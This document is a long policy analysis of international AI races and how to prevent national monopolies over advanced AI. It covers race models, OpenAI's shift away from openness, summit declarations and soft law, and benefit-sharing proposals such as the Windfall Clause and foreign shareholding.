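Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the worry about caution in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

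Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. However, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if µ/(*en*) is more than 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by being careless.

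Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

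Knowledge is dangerous here because it lets teams see when the race is close. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses *s* = 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

Openness would bring more teams into the race and let them see more of each other's progress. It might also reduce µ, since teams using the same methods would be more alike. If µ fell from 2 to 1, the risk for two fully hostile teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability would rise from zero to 50%. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, which could lower enmity. Halving enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. The percentages are only illustrative, and the model leaves out the agreements between teams that supporters of norms hope for.

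People in an experiment also reacted to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on more than 300 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps, with a higher immediate payoff but a growing risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People chose it more often after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more when they were behind, but this came from an exploratory analysis and was significant in only some versions of it. If falling behind does make developers reckless, open research could make those behind more careful by helping them catch up,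 even as it takes away the lead that lets the front-runner be cautious. But the setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### From GPT-2 to closed models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published a paper but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger and larger versions, and in November it released the full model's weights, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt to each one.

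OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In 2020 it published a long paper explaining how it had built the model, and sold access through an API. It explained much less about GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training compute out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety.

Money was a major reason OpenAI became less open. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, because training larger models cost far more than donors were likely to give. An investor that large wants a product that rivals cannot download for free. Safety was also a real concern, but it is a weaker explanation for some of the gaps in the GPT-4 report, such as the model's size, which is no use to a spammer but might be quite useful to a rival lab. Once competition starts, it also tends to reinforce secrecy.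 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this secrecy would make robust public debate about the risks harder.

### Whether the norm bound anyone

OpenAI's leaders had doubts about openness almost from the start. In January 2016, a few weeks after the founding statement, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it would help with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Musk sued the company.

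By the standard that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, the norm was shallow. It required labs to do what already helped them hire, and OpenAI abandoned it when it became a disadvantage. OpenAI's Charter had left room for this. Bostrom had anticipated that a lab might sensibly start open and close later, but that if it can close whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI.

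The norm of openness still had some force. OpenAI evidently felt that it had to justify withholding GPT-2, and later the details of GPT-4, which it would hardly have done if no one had expected it to be open. The issue continued to embarrass the company. *Unbundling AI Openness* recounts that Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its open-source commitments, and offered to drop the suit if the company renamed itself "ClosedAI". Altman later acknowledged that keeping its models closed may have put the company "on the wrong side of history".

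Open research also spread AI capability. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that OpenAI then used for its GPT models. Developers in China and elsewhere have built on it too. If Google had kept the design secret, its rivals would have had to discover it or something as good themselves. This is probably the best evidence that publishing research worked against monopoly. It is weaker evidence that a norm of openness did, since Google had ordinary business reasons to publish.

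Leading developers now reveal less about how they build their models. Major developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford researchers, although the criteria and the list of companies changed. Developers disclosed least about areas like training data and compute. Some companies have still released open-weight models since 2023.

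OpenAI still promises to prevent concentrated power, but Altman's principles of April 2026 include no commitment to publish research. They instead include putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman does not offer many competing providers as an alternative to concentration. OpenAI could keep its promise of wide access by selling everyone revocable access to a model that it alone controls.

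Safety research was supposed to stay open, and Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. But competitors can learn something even from a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Along with the warning, it published summaries of the model's benchmark results, but it restricted access to the model and shared details of unpatched flaws only through confidential channels. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma. A lab that publishes evidence of a danger helps others defend against it, but a rival may infer that the lab has made progress and speed up its own work. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

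Paying labs to report dangers would produce more warnings, but in part of Ding's model it would also make the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. The warnings can still be worth having, because a lab whose only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too will warn only when this reduces the risk overall, even allowing for the rival's response. Ding says public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. However, OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

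## Ethical principles and summit declarations, 2017 to February 2026

Between 2017 and February 2026, while AI companies were becoming more secretive, researchers and governments produced a series of texts setting out shared principles for AI. Most of these texts include some form of promise that everyone should benefit. They are soft law, meaning that they carry political weight but no court will enforce them. None of them forbids a state to keep an AI capability for itself, but they could still work against a national monopoly if they changed government spending, purchasing or laws.

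### What the texts promise about sharing

Researchers and others drew up the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) around a conference in California. The principles contain the wording closest to a rule against national monopoly, but they bind no state. The last of the 23 is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, should be developed "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". Another is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Even these principles concern whom AI should serve and don't address how many countries should be able to build it, so a government that built superintelligence alone could claim to be acting for humanity.

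Governments were more cautious. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In its current form, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asks governments to "foster the sharing of AI knowledge, as appropriate". It defines AI knowledge to include code, algorithms and models, so on a generous reading it encourages sharing even a frontier model, though "as appropriate" leaves the decision to whoever has the model. The Recommendation also calls for the benefits of AI to be "broadly and fairly shared", but that passage is about workplaces.

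The strongest language on sharing is in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021. It gives the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced", which extends to taking part in AI research and development as well as using the results. It also asks states to prevent abuses of market power by monopolies, but that clause is about companies, so a country whose two leading labs competed fiercely would satisfy it and could still have a national monopoly. All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, but the United States was not a member at the time.

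At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI should be used "for good and for all" and welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" (UK Government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Ministers meeting in Seoul in May 2024 went slightly further and recognised that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably" (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

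Sixteen companies made separate promises at Seoul, mostly about safety. One was to protect the weights of unreleased models, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This is sensible security, but it keeps the weights from being shared.

The summit in Paris in February 2025 produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that its aims included making AI "more accessible" and that 58 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said that the statement did not deal sufficiently with national security. The statement created no legal duty for its signatories, and the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classed it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

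Both countries did endorse the declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later, as did China and Russia. Sharing was one of the summit's official themes, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that democratising AI resources "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Governments accepted less than that. In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which India's embassy in Belgrade posted online, they recognise the importance of affordable access to AI resources. They also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a phrase diplomats generally use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. They call the charter "voluntary and non-binding", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration.

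| Text | Who backed it | Legal force and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Thousands of individuals, no governments | None |
| OECD principles, 2019 | 42 countries at first, 46 by the end of 2023 | Political commitment; governments report their policies and the OECD reviews progress |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 member states | Voluntary; each state monitors itself |
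| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Non-binding; no monitoring |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement, 2024 | 10 and 27 countries, each with the EU; not China | Non-binding; no monitoring |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary; companies publish their own safety policies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries on the day; not the United States or Britain | Non-binding; no monitoring of compliance |
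| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund at first | Non-binding; no monitoring |

Governments may have won near-universal support in New Delhi by promising less, which would fit the finding of Downs and colleagues that states tend to choose agreements that demand little of them. But the American and British refusals in Paris had other causes besides the language on access, so they do not show that either government regarded that language as a burden.

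The countries that most need access have also had little influence over many of these efforts. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations review of prominent AI governance initiatives, which found that the G7 countries were party to all of them and more than a hundred countries to none. UNESCO and New Delhi drew in many more states, but wider membership does not fix what Chesterman calls a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. A hundred countries without frontier developers can vote for solidarity, but they have little to offer or threaten if the two or three countries with such developers do nothing.

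### How a non-binding text could change what states do

Soft law can influence domestic law by giving legislators something to copy. A parliament writing its first AI law needs a definition of AI, and companies that sell abroad would like every country to use the same one. The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023, and two binding instruments, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted it, according to an OECD review (2024).

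The same review found that 41 of the 46 countries following the OECD principles had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the principles in writing theirs. This is weaker evidence, because the information came from the governments themselves and many would surely have written a strategy anyway as AI grew more important. Some governments also complained that the principles were too general to put into practice.

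The clause on sharing AI knowledge has had much less visible effect than the definition. The OECD lists joint research, trade agreements that mention AI, and some aid as evidence of progress on international cooperation. For example, Germany ran a programme called FAIR Forward to support open AI development, and the UN Development Programme built a fact-checking tool for use in countries including Zambia and Kenya. These efforts are useful, but no government on the list gave up a capability it had reason to keep.

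Concern for their reputation is supposed to make people and organizations keep public promises. At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and manage severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve published since then. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American labs. Anthropic and OpenAI had such policies before Seoul, so the promise cannot explain theirs. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first ones in February 2025, just before the agreed deadline, the Paris summit. The promise very probably affected at least the timing.

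Developers did less well at keeping an earlier promise, made at Bletchley, where four major companies agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Letting a government test an unreleased model is more demanding than publishing a policy, and outsiders cannot as easily tell whether a company has done it. Sharing frontier AI would be more demanding than either.

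Shared texts can also help governments form coalitions. Ten countries and the European Union declared at Seoul that they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety, and launched one that November. Britain's institute is weaker evidence of what declarations achieve. A statement to the UK Parliament describes its launch around the time of the Bletchley summit, but the same government was organising the summit, so the institute can hardly be a result of the declaration. The international network spread knowledge about testing models to countries that do not build them, but it did not include China, and members intended to share information about models only "as appropriate". A coalition like this might turn a national monopoly into one held by a group of allies, which would matter to the allies but change little for everyone else.

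Setting terms for what governments buy looks like a promising route because it needs no treaty, but it is hard to find a government contract that any of these texts changed. Governments are such large customers that if they all expected a supplier to guarantee continued service, or to let them keep a copy of the model, a supplier that refused would lose business. UNESCO asks states that acquire AI for uses such as policing, welfare and the courts to monitor its social and economic effects, but this does nothing to guarantee continued service. The Brazilian hospital group could follow that clause and still suddenly lose access to its model.

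### Whether soft law becomes binding law

When critics complain that none of this is enforceable, supporters can fairly reply that soft law often comes before binding law. UNESCO writes that AI norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not a binding treaty, but in 1966 states turned much of it into two binding covenants. The United Nations adopted a declaration of principles for outer space in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty followed four years later. Given those timescales, it would be unfair to dismiss the New Delhi declaration within a year. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took a similar view of the Seoul commitments, telling Tech Monitor (2024) that they would need "other regulatory measures" but were an important step towards international governance.

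AI norms have already started to harden in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that legislation now uses the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework. The 2024 Seoul commitments have therefore had at least some effect.

However, the promises about sharing have not become binding law, as those about safety have. California's law even requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, so guarding models is among the practices that moved from soft law into binding law. The governments in New Delhi were still taking note of a voluntary charter nearly seven years after the OECD first asked governments to share AI knowledge as appropriate.

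The difference probably depends on who bears the burden. A common definition of AI saves exporters trouble and requires the leading state to give up almost nothing. Safety rules place some burden on companies, but a government can impose them at home without strengthening a rival. A duty to share would transfer an advantage from the leading state to others, and that state would have to consent. Chesterman notes that most governments outside the European Union have been wary even of ordinary AI regulation, fearing they would lose a competitive advantage.

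The space precedent fits this explanation, since the great powers gave up weapons in orbit that few people thought useful. Human rights fit it less well, because states accepted binding limits on how they treat their own citizens without any obvious strategic gain, although many have since broken those limits. So a norm can become law even when it requires states to give up something they value. For human rights that took 18 years, a long time compared with the pace of AI.

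### Exemptions for security and military use

The copy of the Paris statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) opens with a note that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the approach of the previous summits. The Seoul and New Delhi texts have less obvious limits. Ministers at Seoul accepted a role in managing the risks only of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out any that a government or lab keeps for internal use. In New Delhi, governments qualified the charter on access with the words "while respecting national laws", which include export controls.

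Binding law has similar gaps. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere, notably under an American-led declaration of 2023, but that declaration covers how armed forces should use AI responsibly and has no provision for sharing it.

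These exemptions have a reasonable defence. Military powers would probably not have signed without them, and people in poorer countries mostly want civilian uses of AI, such as better diagnosis, teaching or crop advice. If the texts spread those uses, they would do a lot of good even if every army kept its secrets.

But civilian and military uses of a general-purpose model are hard to separate, so a government that wants to withhold a model only has to decide that doing so is a security matter. None of these texts gives anyone else a say in that decision. In June 2026, four months after endorsing the New Delhi declaration, the United States issued an order against foreign use of two Anthropic models, which the declaration did not prohibit.

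## Benefit-sharing agreements, 2020 to 2026

Governments at the AI summits agreed that everyone should benefit from AI, but they did not settle who would pay for this or how much. Since about 2020, researchers have designed schemes that would settle both. Depending on the scheme, other countries would get computing power, the use of a model, a stake in the company that owns it, or a share of company profits. The promise of these benefits can discourage other countries from racing to build advanced AI only if they believe the promise will be kept.

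### The moral claim to benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. It introduces this claim with two historical examples. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties in 1959. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits of AI.

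Three of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments for sharing AI's benefits appeal to human rights, beneficence and luck. The first is that people have a right to necessities such as health care, and that whoever controls a technology may have to share it if that is the best practical way to provide them. This argument gives people no further claim once they have those necessities. The argument from beneficence has no such limit, because it asks people to do great good whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice. Frontier AI is expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the expense is small compared with the good it could do. The argument from luck starts from inequalities of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country, and they think luckier people should use technology to narrow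 such gaps.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that AI developers should give something back because they draw on centuries of shared knowledge and on today's public schools, power grids and mines. They think nobody can trace contributions to AI finely enough to justify leaving out even a fisherman on a remote island, whose contribution is hard to identify. They add that developers profit from a world economy whose trade rules treat poor countries unjustly, and so share a duty to correct that injustice.

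People's needs and contributions can give them a claim to some of what AI produces without giving them a claim to control it, a distinction Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make explicitly. A state that built AGI alone and paid everyone on Earth a generous income from it could satisfy the first claim and still hold a monopoly. An argument against the monopoly itself would need another basis, such as the danger of letting one state impose its will on others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this danger but do not develop the argument.

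### The Windfall Clause

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed one of the most precise schemes, in which AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. They introduced it in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) and expanded it in a full report of the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). The clause takes effect when a company's annual profit passes 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Above that point it works like an income tax, with higher rates on each further slice of profit.

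In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe the following:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Profit in the slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
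| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The payment comes to just under a tenth of the profit. Companies with smaller windfalls would owe far less. In a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size, a company with a profit of $150 billion would owe $300 million.

The clause is cheap to sign early, while a windfall is still unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of the windfall in the example, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected present cost at about $650 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They think American directors could sign without breaching their duty to shareholders, because courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. For example, the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 eventually brought him $5.3 billion, but nobody could have called them excessive when they were granted, because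 investors had valued the company at only $100 million that year.

However, a company has more reason to escape a promise to share its windfall as the windfall gets closer. From 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI wanted to drop the cap to attract investors. OpenAI dropped it in its October 2025 restructuring, before the cap had cost investors anything. The non-profit instead received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and pledged $25 billion to causes including medical research. This may well do more good than the cap would have done.

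*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more optimistic about companies keeping their word. It adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner has to share, losing the race is less bad for a company, so companies take more precautions. Companies in the model gain by joining, and none has a reason to leave partway through, though some may want to renegotiate.

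The paper does not settle how a clause would work across borders when some competitors are not companies. A company's signature does not bind its government, which could tax away the windfall before any of it reached foreigners. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing a company from its obligations if the clause and taxes together cost too much. That would make it easier for companies to sign, but it would give the home government's taxes priority over payments to foreigners.

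### Sharing resources, access or profits

Dennis and colleagues compare sharing profits with sharing AI resources or access to AI systems. Whether the giver can take the benefit back matters a great deal to a country that might rely on such an arrangement.

| What the giver shares | What it costs the giver | Whether the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| *Resources:* computing time in the cloud | Scarce chips it could use for its own models | Yes, at any time |
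| *Resources:* chips delivered abroad | The same, and a greater risk of helping a rival | Not easily, but it can refuse to supply more |
| *Resources:* training, data and research methods | Part of its technical lead | No |
| *Access:* use of a model through an API | Running costs and some revenue | Yes, at any time |
| *Access:* open weights | Control over who uses the model and how | No |
| *Profits:* cash | Money that shareholders or taxpayers would have kept | It can stop paying, but cannot recover what it has paid |

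Only shared resources would directly help more countries build advanced AI. Leading states guard these most closely, and one resource is often of little use without the rest. Chips, for example, don't help a country that lacks engineers and reliable electricity. Access to AI systems is easier to give, but about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in January 2025 a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would have taken at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Cash avoids these problems because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, but it does not reduce the giver's technical lead.

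Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing schemes might also be unnecessary. Prices for using AI have fallen quickly, and companies have their own reasons to look for customers everywhere. Markets could therefore spread the use of AI widely without any agreement, though they would not guarantee customers continued access.

### Foreign shareholders in a national company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which an American company developing AGI would sell shares to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including those of rival countries, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom points out that nationalising AGI in the US would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. Share ownership is also very unequal, but less so on a rough calculation. Its worldwide Gini coefficient, where 0 is perfect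 equality and 1 is the most extreme inequality, is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, compared with about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

Shareholders' votes would not have to be proportional to their financial stake. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and suggests that only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the shares with more votes. If one in every 100 shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the owners of the 1,000-vote shares would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread both votes and profits widely, but a government worried about foreign influence would probably choose a distribution of votes closer to this example.

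The United States could still legally forbid a product, halt the company's development work or restrict its sales abroad, whatever the shareholders wanted. Under the full scheme, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Even if it kept these promises, foreigners could receive dividends from a technology they were not allowed to buy. In one version, the government would also help a single company buy up or hold back its competitors, which would create a national monopoly with foreign shareholders.

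Bostrom admits that a stake like this would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own AGI projects, though it might make them hurry less. The defence of the scheme is that the realistic alternatives, such as a secret national project, would give rivals even more reason to race.

### What a country that is behind would accept

A simple bargain, with illustrative numbers, shows what would have to change for a rival to stop racing. Suppose the first country to build AGI wins a prize worth 100, and a country behind the leader can race at a cost of 4 for a 10% chance of winning. That country can expect to gain 6 from racing (10% of 100, minus 4).

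If the follower is certain that the leader will keep its promise, it should accept any offer above 6 to stay out. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, the leader must promise more than 12. At 5%, the leader would have to promise more than 120, which exceeds the whole prize.

The leader has a limit too. It expects 90 from racing, leaving its own costs aside, so it should not pay more than 10 to be rid of its rival. The two can therefore agree only if the follower puts the chance of payment above 60%. More generally, for a prize *V* and a follower with a chance *p* of winning at a cost *c*, the follower's confidence must exceed

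1 − *c*/(*pV*).

Below that level, a leader that intended to keep its promise would rather race than offer enough for others to accept. Offering more may also be self-defeating, because the leader can save more by breaking a larger promise.

The closer the race, the more confident the follower must be of payment before it agrees to stay out. If it had a 50% chance of winning, it would have to be more than 92% confident. Benefit sharing therefore looks better suited to keeping a distant follower out of the race than to stopping China or the United States, the two countries whose restraint would matter most.

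A danger that threatens both sides makes agreement easier. Suppose racing carried a 20% risk of a disaster that destroyed the prize, and a developer without rivals could avoid that disaster. The follower would expect 4 from racing and the leader 72. The leader could pay up to 28, and the follower might accept that offer even with a 15% chance of being paid, since 15% of 28 is slightly more than 4.

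*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two evenly matched states and finds that danger by itself restrains neither of them. A disaster would hurt a state just as much if its rival had caused it, so waiting offers no protection. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize *V*. If deploying AGI costs *I* and the AI has a chance *π* of being safe, going first pays better than coming second whenever

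*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

With a cost of 10 and a 50% chance of safety, going first is worthwhile for any prize above 20 if the loser gets nothing. The prize has to exceed 40 if the loser gets a quarter of it, and 100 if the loser gets 40%. With an equal split, going first is never worthwhile. Giving the loser a small share would therefore do little to discourage a race for a very large prize.

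*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs and also finds that the prize drives most of the racing. The labs complete the last stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Gan attributes 44% to 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe to the contest for the prize, depending on how dangerous AI is, and the rest to each lab's neglect of the harm it might do to the others. But Gan's labs want commercial leadership, whereas a state that fears domination may care more about its rival's power than about its own share of the profits.

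### Making the promise hard to break

A leader could make its offer more believable by handing over something the follower would keep even if the rest never came. In the earlier example, the follower has a 10% chance of winning. If the leader offers it 9 but has only a 50% chance of delivering, the offer is worth 4.5, so the follower races. If the leader hands over assets worth 4 of the 9 in advance, the follower gets 9 if the leader keeps its word and 4 if not, an average of 6.5. The follower now does better by accepting, although the leader has not promised any more.

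A third party might hold a copy of the leading country's model weights in escrow and release it to other countries if the leader cut off their access. The copy would lose value as newer models appeared, so the leader would have to keep replacing it. The leader's security officials would also worry that someone might steal the copy.

Chips in other countries are harder to move secretly. Bostrom suggests putting some of the company's data centres in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. Those countries could then use the machines until they wore out, unless the manufacturer had built in a way to disable them remotely. Bostrom also describes a system in which several countries hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the United States. The data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries regularly sent a signal to keep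 them running. This would let other countries punish a broken promise, but it would not give them any AI.

Equity works through political pressure. If influential Americans and foreigners own shares in the same company, both groups will lobby against confiscation. But a government that feared for national security might override them, and foreign shareholders can't vote in American elections.

Treaty penalties could also deter cheating. Countries that make essential parts of the chip supply chain might agree to withhold them from a leader that stopped sharing. However, Downs and colleagues showed that the more a treaty demands, the stronger the punishment has to be, and a state with a decisive lead in AI may no longer need other countries' chips. Collateral is therefore most useful if the leader hands it over before anyone knows who will win. The follower could take the collateral and keep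 racing, so it would also have to offer some assurance, such as inspections.

### How sharing worked for vaccines

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine alliances set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines and share them among rich and poor countries. They aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but COVAX did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and received doses first. COVAX also relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and the Indian government stopped exports for most of 2021 after infections surged there.

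Nearly a billion doses is a large achievement, and many people in poor countries would have waited longer without them. But the shortfall came when vaccines were scarcest, as governments supplied their own citizens first. A promise to share AI could fail in the same way if a leading state ran short of computing power in a crisis.

The WHO has tried to secure pandemic influenza vaccines for poorer countries by signing contracts with companies in advance. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Companies that want virus samples from the WHO's laboratory network must first sign a contract setting out what they will give in return. A vaccine maker can, for example, promise to donate a tenth of its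 vaccines as it makes them during a pandemic, or to reserve a tenth for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also contribute $28 million a year between them.

Like the Windfall Clause, these contracts bind companies before anyone knows who will profit. The money has been arriving, but the promises to supply vaccine are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. The contracts bind only the companies, so a government could still block exports, as India's did.

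Indonesia could bargain because it had something the vaccine makers needed. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who think benefit sharing in global health has usually fallen short, look for similar leverage in AI. They point to India, which offers technology companies their largest open market, but most poorer countries have much less to withhold.

### What AI developers and governments have shared

Governments have committed only small sums to sharing AI. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Most of the larger sums are pledges. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries. By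 comparison, Google spent an estimated $191 million on the computing power to train one model, Gemini Ultra.

Companies have announced more benefit-sharing, but mostly as investments. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, including a laboratory to support local entrepreneurs. Dennis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme.

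Access to AI has spread faster than money, mostly for commercial reasons. In January 2025 no leading developer charged less in poorer countries. That August, OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and in November it began giving new subscribers there a free year. India was already OpenAI's second-largest market, so the company had a commercial reason to make these offers even without a norm of benefit sharing. The American AI Exports Program, which the US government created in 2025, is also a way to sell American technology abroad.

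### Whether sharing deepens dependence

Even generous sharing could leave other countries in a weaker bargaining position. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that it may amount to dependency, with poorer countries choosing between American and Chinese suppliers while power concentrates further in those two states. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state might exploit its position. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for political support. It could wait until other countries relied on its models, then threaten to cut them off. It might also attach conditions from the start, such as a ban on developing competing models.

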